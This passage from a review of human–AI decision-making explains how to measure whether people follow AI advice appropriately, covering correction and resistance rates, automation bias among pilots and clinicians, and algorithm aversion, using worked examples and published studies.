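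In the 1,000-case example, suppose the person follows the tool in 117 of the 130 cases where only the tool is right, and resists it in 32 of the 80 where only the person is right. The correction rate is 90 per cent and the resistance rate is 40 per cent. Adding the 720 cases where both were right from the start gives 869 right answers, or 86.9 per cent, which beats both the person alone (80 per cent) and the tool alone (85 per cent).

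Now suppose the person follows the tool in a fixed share f of disagreements, regardless of the case. The number of right answers is

720 + 130f + 80(1 − f) = 800 + 50f,

so the score is 80 per cent plus 5f percentage points. Even if the person always follows the tool, the score only reaches the tool's own 85 per cent.

| Behaviour in the 210 disagreements | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Follows overall | Score |
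|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 82.5% |
| Follows 165 times at random | 79% | 79% | 79% | 83.9% |
| Follows 165 times with some discrimination | 90% | 60% | 79% | 86.9% |
| Always follows | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85.0% |

The third and fourth people have the same adherence, but one scores three points higher and is the only person in the table to achieve synergy. When people choose between two answers, synergy therefore comes from telling good advice from bad, and adherence alone cannot produce it.

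In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) distinguish how often people follow a tool from how well they choose when to follow it. In their example, the tool is right in seven of ten cases and the person follows it in seven. All ten decisions are right if the three overrides fall on the tool's three errors, but only four are right if the overrides fall on three of its correct answers.

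If someone follows advice at random, their correction and resistance rates add to 100 per cent, apart from chance variation. A higher total is a sign that the person can tell good advice from bad. The person who scored 86.9 per cent has a total of 130 per cent.

This calculation gives a less favourable picture of the people in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw the AI's advice without an explanation had a correction rate of 29.6 per cent and a resistance rate of 71.9 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the high resistance rate as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice. However, the two rates add up to only about 101 per cent. People switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (28.1 per cent) as when it was right (29.6 per cent), so the high resistance rate mainly reflects a tendency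 to reject the AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

A report on a tool should give both the correction rate and the resistance rate. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised the correction rate but lowered the resistance rate, so either figure alone would have been misleading. A better overall score also doesn't prove that people are telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but their effect on how often people followed advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice.

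Measuring both rates also takes many cases, because they leave out every case where the person and the tool agree at first. Even with 1,000 cases, the resistance rate in the example is based on only 80, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 50 per cent. Researchers can get more useful cases by choosing ones that the tool gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was right on 86 per cent of reviews in general, but they selected reviews for the experiment so that it was right on only half. People who see that many errors may become more sceptical of the tool than they would be at work.

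### Following too often or in the wrong cases

Some of the tool's errors give no warning, so people can't be expected to choose correctly every time they disagree with it. A fairer benchmark is someone who makes the best use of the available clues. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the tool's advice, and knows how likely each answer is to be right in cases like it.

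Suppose the 1,000 cases are photographs, and the 210 disagreements depend on how sharp the picture is:

| | Disagreements | Tool right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photographs | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| Blurred photographs | 90 | 20 | 70 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the tool on sharp photographs and the person on blurred ones. This settles 180 disagreements correctly and gives a total score of 90 per cent, so combining the two can add at most five percentage points to the tool's own score.

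The person who scored 86.9 per cent followed the tool 165 times, whereas the ideal decision-maker follows it 120 times. Anyone who follows it 165 times should do so on all 120 sharp photographs and on 45 of the blurred ones, which would give an expected score of 87.5 per cent. The shortfall from 90 per cent therefore has two parts:

- **Reliance loss:** 2.5 points, from following the tool too often.
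- **Discrimination loss:** 0.6 points, from following it in the wrong cases.

Someone else might follow the tool exactly 120 times but choose those cases at random. That person would score 82.9 per cent, with no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 7.1 points. Advice to follow the tool more often or less often would not help them, but learning that it is less accurate on blurred photographs would.

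Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The AI's explanations had not improved people's scores, and Bansal and others suspected that the explanations made people follow the AI too readily. Guo and colleagues found that people followed it too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

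The size of that loss is uncertain because hardly any two questions are alike, which makes it hard to estimate how likely the AI was to be right on each. The main calculation in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the answers, which exaggerates what a real person could achieve. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious calculation, which groups similar cases, supported the same conclusions.

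### Agreement without influence

Campagner and colleagues measure how much a tool changes people's minds. Their influence index is the AI's agreement with the person's final answers minus its agreement with the person's first answers, with both adjusted for chance. An adjusted agreement of 0 is what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement.

In the 1,000-case example, the person who scored 86.9 per cent agreed with the tool in 79 per cent of cases at first and 95.5 per cent at the end. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, chance would produce 50 per cent agreement. Adjusted for chance, the figures are 0.58 and 0.91, and the influence index is 0.33.

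Campagner and colleagues calculated the index for four medical studies, which involved 330 clinicians in total. The studies cover several of the diagnostic tasks described in the previous section.

| Study | Final answers that matched the AI | Answers changed to match the AI | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 81% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Heart traces | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Spinal X-rays | 72% | 19% | 0.27 |
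| Knee scans | 71% | 3% | 0.00 |

The orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays and the radiologists reading knee scans agreed with the AI about equally often. But the orthopaedists often changed their answers to match the AI's, while the radiologists, when they agreed with it, had usually reached the same answer before seeing its advice. A hospital that tracked only agreement would have concluded that the two groups relied on the AI equally.

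The contrast may be smaller than it appears in the table. The X-ray study was very small, and when Campagner and colleagues divided the radiologists by expertise, confidence or skill, every group had a small positive index, between 0.03 and 0.18. The index also rises when people switch to a wrong answer, so interpreting it requires the correction and resistance rates as well.

### What people say about trust

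A questionnaire is much cheaper than recording first and final answers, but people's reported trust is a poor guide to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI did follow its advice more often, but their self-reports accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes a study in which radiologists rated the same advice lower when it carried an AI label, although the label did not affect their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice. Conversely, Schemmer and colleagues found a correction rate about nine points higher among people who saw explanations, although average trust was practically the same in both groups, at 4.4 and 4.45 out of seven.

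A larger gap between trust and behaviour appears in Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Before learning whether each recommendation was right, participants chose whether to accept it and rated how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it.

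Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, by an average of 0.77 points on a seven-point scale. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16 per cent of the right ones (112 of 680). The researchers counted decisions that ran out of time as rejections. Leaving these out changes the figures only slightly, to 52 and 13 per cent.

Trust ratings alone could mislead a manager into thinking that staff would spot bad advice and reject it. People may accept recommendations they trust less because they can only accept or reject them, and a recommendation can lose some trust and still seem good enough to accept. However, the results are averages, so they do not show that the people who accepted a wrong recommendation were the ones who doubted it.

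Choudhury and colleagues also did not record a first answer. Some participants may have accepted a wrong diagnosis because they would have made the same one themselves, in which case the AI did not mislead them. A control group judging the same patients without AI would have shown how common this was. The AI's error rate was far higher than a hospital would tolerate in a real tool, and most participants were nurses, who may not normally make such diagnoses. The study is good evidence that trust ratings do not always match behaviour, but it does not show how often clinicians accept wrong advice at work.

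### How asking for a first answer changes behaviour

Asking people to record an answer before they see the tool's advice can change how much they rely on that advice. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may anchor on their first answer and stay too close to it when they decide again. They also note that in many real decisions nobody makes an independent judgement before the AI is involved. A test that asks for one may therefore underestimate how often people will follow the tool at work.

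Guo and colleagues found signs of such an effect when they reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and others on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. Some participants gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and the others saw the AI's prediction immediately. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Their rate of following the AI was closer to the ideal, but they were no better at choosing when to follow it. Some organisations require a first answer as a remedy for over-reliance.

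If staff will see the advice immediately in practice, a test can randomly assign people to three groups. The first works without the tool, the second sees the advice from the start, and the third answers before seeing the advice and then gives a final answer. The third group provides the correction and resistance rates. These rates are probably a fair guide to normal work if the third group's final answers match the tool's about as often as the second group's do, both when the advice is right and when it is wrong. If the match rates differ, comparing the first two groups still shows how much right and wrong advice changes people's answers on average, but not which individuals changed their minds.

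## Why people accept wrong advice

Someone who follows a tool's wrong advice may never have looked at the evidence against it, or may have looked and believed the tool anyway. Correction and resistance rates do not distinguish these two cases, which need different remedies. Displaying the evidence more prominently should help people who never looked at it, but will do little for people who saw it and still believed the tool.

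### Automation bias in the cockpit

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned flying. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers reported on pilots who flew simulated flights with opportunities for omission and commission errors. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" signs that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Staff who are asked why they accepted a tool's advice may therefore give a sincere but false account of what they checked.

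Pilots can also miss events without automation, so a study needs a comparison group to show that automation caused the misses. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. For half of the students, an aid announced these events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always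 right.

| What the aid did | Events | Right responses with aid | Right responses without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Failed to announce it | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. Some of these figures are calculated from the averages in the NASA report.

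The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that students without the aid did better, and Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) took the result as a warning about modern cockpit design. Both are right about the 12 events where the aid failed. But over all 100 events, students with the aid gave five more correct responses, because the aid prevented more errors than it caused.

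### Experienced and inexperienced doctors

Doctors follow wrong advice too, even though they know far more about their work than students know about flying. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

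| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. All the radiologists saw suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have misjudged without them.

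In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some of the scans, the AI had wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

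Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found an even starker contrast, but from very little data. When their autism tool was wrong, trainees were right 0 per cent of the time and fully trained clinicians 67 per cent, which works out as none of four decisions and four of six.

Expertise in the task probably helps because experts can compare the tool's judgement with their own. Knowing about AI is a different skill and may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025, involved 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half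 of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

Physicians given clean recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered ones scored 73.3 per cent. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had altered recommendations. If the whole loss came from those three, scores on them fell by an average of about 23 percentage points. The trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The training may therefore have reduced the damage without preventing it. The trial also had no group without AI, so the result does not show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none.

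### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would stop believing an AI after seeing what happened to their patients. In two experiments, 223 physicians decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 fictional patients, and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. A supposed AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the rest as less sensitive.

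The patients' labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70 per cent recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each type of patient.

| | Drug works | Drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
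| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51 | 47 |
| True effectiveness | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made the AI's error harder to detect. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65 per cent of that group would have recovered, compared with 48 per cent of the other group, a difference consistent with the labels. They also left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison. A hospital that gives a treatment mainly to the patients its software selects can miss the software's errors in the same way.

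The physicians' mistake in the second experiment is harder to excuse. They gave the useless drug to about 11 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients and withheld it from the other 19, and patients were equally likely to recover in both groups. The physicians still rated the drug's effectiveness at 47. The AI is probably not the main cause of that mistake, since people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. The 20-point gap between the ratings for the two types of patient does show the AI's influence.

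Vinas and colleagues did not include a group whose labels came from a human expert, so the results may reflect trust in labels generally. In their earlier experiments, internet volunteers made the same mistakes without being told that the labels came from an AI.

### A working AI with its own mistakes

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a real AI model rather than made-up errors. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

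In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side of the threshold. In 29, an expert who had been wrong followed it to the right side. Despite the larger number of harmful switches, the AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the true percentage overall, reducing their average error from about 14 points to 12.

The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the share of wrong advice that the experts accepted must be higher. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 24 per cent one week could easily estimate 27 per cent two weeks later, and nobody repeated the task without AI to measure this variation.

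### Failing to look

Skitka's report also describes an experiment on whether people ignore contrary evidence or fail to look for it. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine plane. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, but the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem that varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges.

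Students averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). Most chose the more reliable source. In two similar experiments, about a car and a nuclear power plant, participants also showed no general preference for the computer, but they did favour whichever source indicated a need to act. This preference may explain some of the commission errors in the flight experiment, because the aid there usually prompted people to act.

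Skitka concludes that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they act before checking other sources. The evidence is indirect, because reading about an engine fire is very different from handling one. The explanation fits better when checking would settle the matter, as with a gauge that shows a normal reading. It fits less well for mammograms, which can remain ambiguous after a careful look, so a wrong suggestion may still sway the decision.

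### Effort and the cost of checking

Accepting advice can save work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut two radiologists' average reading time per examination from 21 seconds to 13. Sensitivity fell by 7 per cent and specificity rose by 28 per cent. The radiologists may have searched less thoroughly or demanded more evidence before flagging a case. Either would produce this pattern.

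People may not notice that they are thinking less carefully. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and others in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with a conversational AI. The clinicians felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even in cases where they had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

However, tools do not always save effort. AuntMinnie reports that in the eye-tracking study of British breast screeners described earlier, readers typically took 25 seconds on cases without AI marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. The students in Skitka's study reported trying equally hard with and without the aid. Those with the aid also steered no better, so if it freed any attention, they do not seem to have used it well.

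Some kinds of output are harder to check than others. Sánchez explains that a doctor can check a mark on an image by looking at the marked spot, but checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is why AI has helped more in detection than in open-ended diagnosis.

The same idea may help explain the British screeners' results. When they had the AI, they missed many more of the cancers it had not marked, but they did not raise more false alarms on the harmless cases it had wrongly marked. A screener can reject a false mark by looking at one place, but has to search the whole image to find an unmarked cancer. Checking also takes more effort if people lose the skill to do the task without the tool.

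### Divided attention and time pressure

Many researchers have linked automation bias to multitasking. The flight experiment fits this idea, because steering took up most of the students' attention. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected participants' omission and commission errors. Divided attention may make the bias worse in some settings, but people can show it without much distraction.

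Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by giving the pathologists a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The AI led them from a right answer to a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. Their estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points under time pressure and 19 points otherwise, but with so few cases and such varied errors, that difference could easily be due to chance. Across all the assessments, which are better evidence, the pathologists moved significantly further towards the AI's estimate when time was short.

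### Anchoring

Anchoring means giving too much weight to a number or opinion because it came first. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the pathologist's own earlier estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's (0.44). An expert who first estimated 20 per cent and then saw the AI's estimate of 40 per cent would typically have ended up close to 30. If the true figure was 20, the AI's estimate would have moved the expert's to the wrong side of the 25 per cent threshold.

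Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but a weight of 0.44 is not necessarily too high, because someone with two independent and equally good estimates should weight them about equally. Stronger evidence of bias is that the pathologists also moved towards the AI's poor estimates, though by less than towards its good ones. Even this was a mistake only if they could have recognised which estimates were poor.

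### Authority and responsibility

People may accept wrong advice from any adviser they take seriously, not only from a computer they assume knows best. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), physicians received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice made them less accurate regardless of the label.

Other results also count against blind faith in machines as the explanation. Skitka's students thought the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this AI's reliability had a detectable effect on how often they gave the drug.

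Another explanation is that people feel less responsible when a tool shares the work. Skitka's students who felt more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). However, they answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been explaining what they had already done.

If diffused responsibility leads people to accept wrong advice, making them feel responsible should help, but attempts to do this have been disappointing. Mosier and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

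Skitka also tested several remedies in an experiment with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid. Telling students they must verify the instructions did not help significantly either. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced the average number of commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not affect omission errors.

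In hiring, too, specific warnings may work better than reminders of responsibility. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job candidates with an AI, participants warned about system errors clicked on the more detailed information an average of 22 times, compared with 15 for those told they were responsible for the decision and 12 for those given no special instructions. Individuals varied widely, and more clicks do not necessarily mean better decisions.

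### Whether the experiments exaggerate the problem

Wrong advice was often far more common in these experiments than it would be from a good tool in real use. It made up 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammography experiment and half of the recommendations to one group in the Pakistani trial. By contrast, *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, a review of seven studies with 447,676 screening examinations, put the rate of missed cancers between 0.02 and 0.12 per cent, depending on the AI's alarm threshold. False alarms were much more common, at 11 to 72 per cent. This objection to the experiments therefore applies strongly to missed cancers but only weakly to false alarms.

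The total harm from wrong advice depends heavily on how often the advice is wrong. If the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were equally accurate on right suggestions, and equally accurate on wrong ones, whatever the tool's error rate, they would be right 62 per cent of the time with a tool that erred in 30 per cent of cases and 77 per cent of the time with one that erred in 5 per cent. By a similar calculation, Skitka's aid, which failed on 12 per cent of events, would have stopped being useful overall if it had failed on more than about 20 per cent.

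These calculations don't account for how people react to each error, which may get worse as errors become rarer. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, they have several tasks to do and their shift is ending. A participant who sees many obvious errors may become suspicious, while a doctor who has seen none for a month may stop checking. Experiments with frequent errors can therefore overstate the total harm but understate how likely people are to miss any single error.

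Some of the tools were also simulated. Invented errors may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones, so the exact acceptance rates do not carry over to a product. But the effect itself does not depend on simulation:

- The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* followed a working model's own errors.
- *Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart traces that software had wrongly interpreted as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drugs.
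- In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians changed from right to wrong in 33 of 800 readings, or 4.1 per cent, when they had a language model's help.

The last study also found a large benefit. The junior physicians' most common error, putting the most serious type of plaque in a lower category, fell from 88 readings to 21. Like Skitka's aid, a real tool can therefore cause automation bias and still be worth using.

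### When following wrong advice is reasonable

If a tool is usually right and checking takes time, accepting some wrong advice may be the best policy available. Checking is worthwhile when

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × harm avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors. If 30 per cent of the advice is wrong, catching one error takes about 21 minutes on average. If only 1 per cent is wrong, it takes more than ten hours. A hospital might spend that long to avoid missing a cancer, but few offices would do so to avoid misfiling a letter.

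The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and the inexperienced ones were right only about 80 per cent of the time even when the suggestion was correct. If they recognised the first ten as correct, they had good reason to defer to the supposed AI on difficult images. Wrong advice lowered their scores, but that doesn't show they were foolish to follow it.

The objection hardly applies to Skitka's students. They could check the aid by glancing at gauges they knew were always right, and skipping the check did not measurably improve their steering. They had little at stake, though, and a pilot with passengers might check the gauges more often.

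Vinas and colleagues accept that their physicians may have had good reason to follow the labels. The disease and drug were unfamiliar, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong grounds not to. These reasons could justify giving more of the drug to the "highly sensitive" patients, but not the ratings of effectiveness, which the physicians should have based on the 60 outcomes they had seen.

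When staff skip checks because checking is not worth the time, urging them to be vigilant is unlikely to change much. An organisation can instead make checking quicker, for instance by showing the relevant laboratory result beside the recommendation, or require checks only for the kinds of cases where the tool is known to fail.

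## Why people reject right advice and ignore alarms

Ignoring good advice can do as much harm as following bad advice. In four of the medical studies described earlier, doctors with an AI did worse than the AI alone, mostly because they kept their own wrong answers after seeing the AI's right ones. Some people reject a tool because they have seen it make mistakes. Others take its advice seriously but misjudge how much it adds to what they already know, or have goals that its advice doesn't reflect. Staff may ignore alarms because they have learned that most are false.

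### Abandoning a tool after it makes a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to predict how well students had done on a business degree, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same information. Participants could earn money for accuracy, but first had to choose whether their own predictions or the model's would count. Before choosing, one group saw how the model had done on 15 students. Another group made its own predictions and saw the results, a third saw both sets of results, and a fourth saw neither.

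People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it predicted better than they did. On a 100-point scale, the model's predictions were off by an average of 22 points and the people's by 27. Across five such studies, 83 per cent of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet even they tended to choose it less often than people who had not seen its results. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly discourage people from relying on their own judgement.

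In two of the studies, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers and made almost twice as much error as the model. Seeing the model perform still made them less willing to use it. The same happened when people chose between the model and another participant, so pride in one's own judgement cannot fully explain the reluctance.

Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and suggest that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. People who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and the human, but most still chose the human. A tool may therefore have to look clearly better than a person before people will let it make a decision.

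Any honest demonstration of a forecasting tool will include errors, because most outcomes are not perfectly predictable. Showing staff their own errors on the same cases gives them a fair comparison, but these results suggest this may not be enough to persuade them.

### Letting people adjust the output

People can become much more willing to use an algorithm's output when they have a little control over it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, had 288 people forecast school pupils' results on a maths test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 per cent chose to use it, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

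The amount of control people had over the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a second experiment, 47 per cent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, 71 per cent when they could adjust them by 10 or by 5 percentiles, and 68 per cent when they could adjust them by only 2. Those in the last group who chose the model changed its forecasts by an average of 1.3 percentiles. In both experiments, people who could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors, because more of them used it.

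The benefit also persisted after people received feedback. In a third experiment, people made one round of forecasts, learned how well they had done and then chose a method for the next round. Those who could adjust the model in the first round were more likely to choose it again than those who had to use it unchanged.

Letting people adjust a tool's output only slightly encourages them to use it but provides no real oversight. A doctor who can move a risk score by only two points cannot correct the score when the tool has badly underestimated a patient's risk. People who are there to catch serious errors need to be able to overrule the tool completely, even if they sometimes do so wrongly.

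### Preferring the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They asked people to make estimates, such as the weight of a person in a photograph or the future popularity of a song, and then gave them advice. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. In the 2015 experiments, most people who had not seen the model perform chose it, and Logg and colleagues also tested people who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. The studies also offered different alternatives to the algorithm, and the preference for it was weaker when people compared it with their own judgement instead of another adviser's. The preference was also weaker among professional forecasters, who relied on the algorithm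 less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. A tool for experts therefore faces several obstacles, because its users have their own judgement to defend and will see the tool make mistakes at work.

The kind of task also matters. According to *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review of many such experiments, people prefer AI if they think it is more capable than a human and do not think the task needs a personal touch. Otherwise, they prefer the human, as one of the researchers explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI*. The same person might welcome software that checks bank transactions for fraud but object to software that chooses a therapy.

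Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from more than 76,000 people and found an average aversion to AI of only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Reactions varied with the type of task and even with the term researchers used for the AI. General findings about trust in algorithms are therefore a poor guide to how an organisation's own staff will treat a particular tool.

### Clinicians who keep their own answers

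Professionals can ignore a tool even when they know it is fairly accurate. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper (2025) tested 223 dermatologists, most of them recruited through a German professional association. Each rated 24 skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw an AI's rating and could then revise their own. The AI was right on 19 of the 24 lesions, and the dermatologists knew it was about 80 per cent accurate.

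With the AI's help, participants' accuracy rose from 63.9 to 64.9 per cent. They would have scored 79 per cent if they had always followed its advice. They corrected their first answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10 per cent) where it was wrong and the AI was right. They kept their first answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86 per cent) where it was right and the AI was wrong.

The two rates add up to less than 100 per cent, which would normally mean people followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, but the scoring may be responsible. A rating for a malignant lesion counted as right only if it was above 60, and the AI's ratings were always 15 to 25 points from one end of the scale. For example, a dermatologist might always move 30 per cent of the way towards the AI's rating. If the AI wrongly rates a malignant lesion at 20, a right answer of 75 falls to 58.5 and becomes wrong. If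 the AI rightly rates it at 80, a wrong answer of 45 rises only to 55.5 and stays wrong. Küper found that the dermatologists moved slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice.

More experienced dermatologists trusted and relied on the AI less, although they were barely more accurate on their own. Before seeing the AI's rating, those with more than five years' experience were right 64.1 per cent of the time, compared with 63.5 per cent for the others.

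In other settings, experts may have good reason to keep their own answers. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a study of 652 physicians in which a modern AI model did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than experts. A hospital that wants its specialists to follow an AI more often should first check that the AI outperforms them on the hospital's own patients.

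### Radiologists who misjudged what the AI added

People can also take a tool's advice into account and gain nothing from it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists first saw figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 examples of its output. In a survey afterwards, only 16 per cent thought the AI was inaccurate, so general distrust is unlikely to explain the results.

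All the radiologists saw the X-rays, and the researchers randomly varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. For each possible abnormality, the radiologist gave a probability and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

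The experiment had three versions:

- **No repeats:** 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 under each of the four conditions.
- **Repeats after a break:** 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- **AI second:** 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

The last two versions show how the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the AI, while in the first, a radiologist's memory of a patient can't affect the results.

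The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to those predictions, but on average were no more accurate and took about 4 per cent longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

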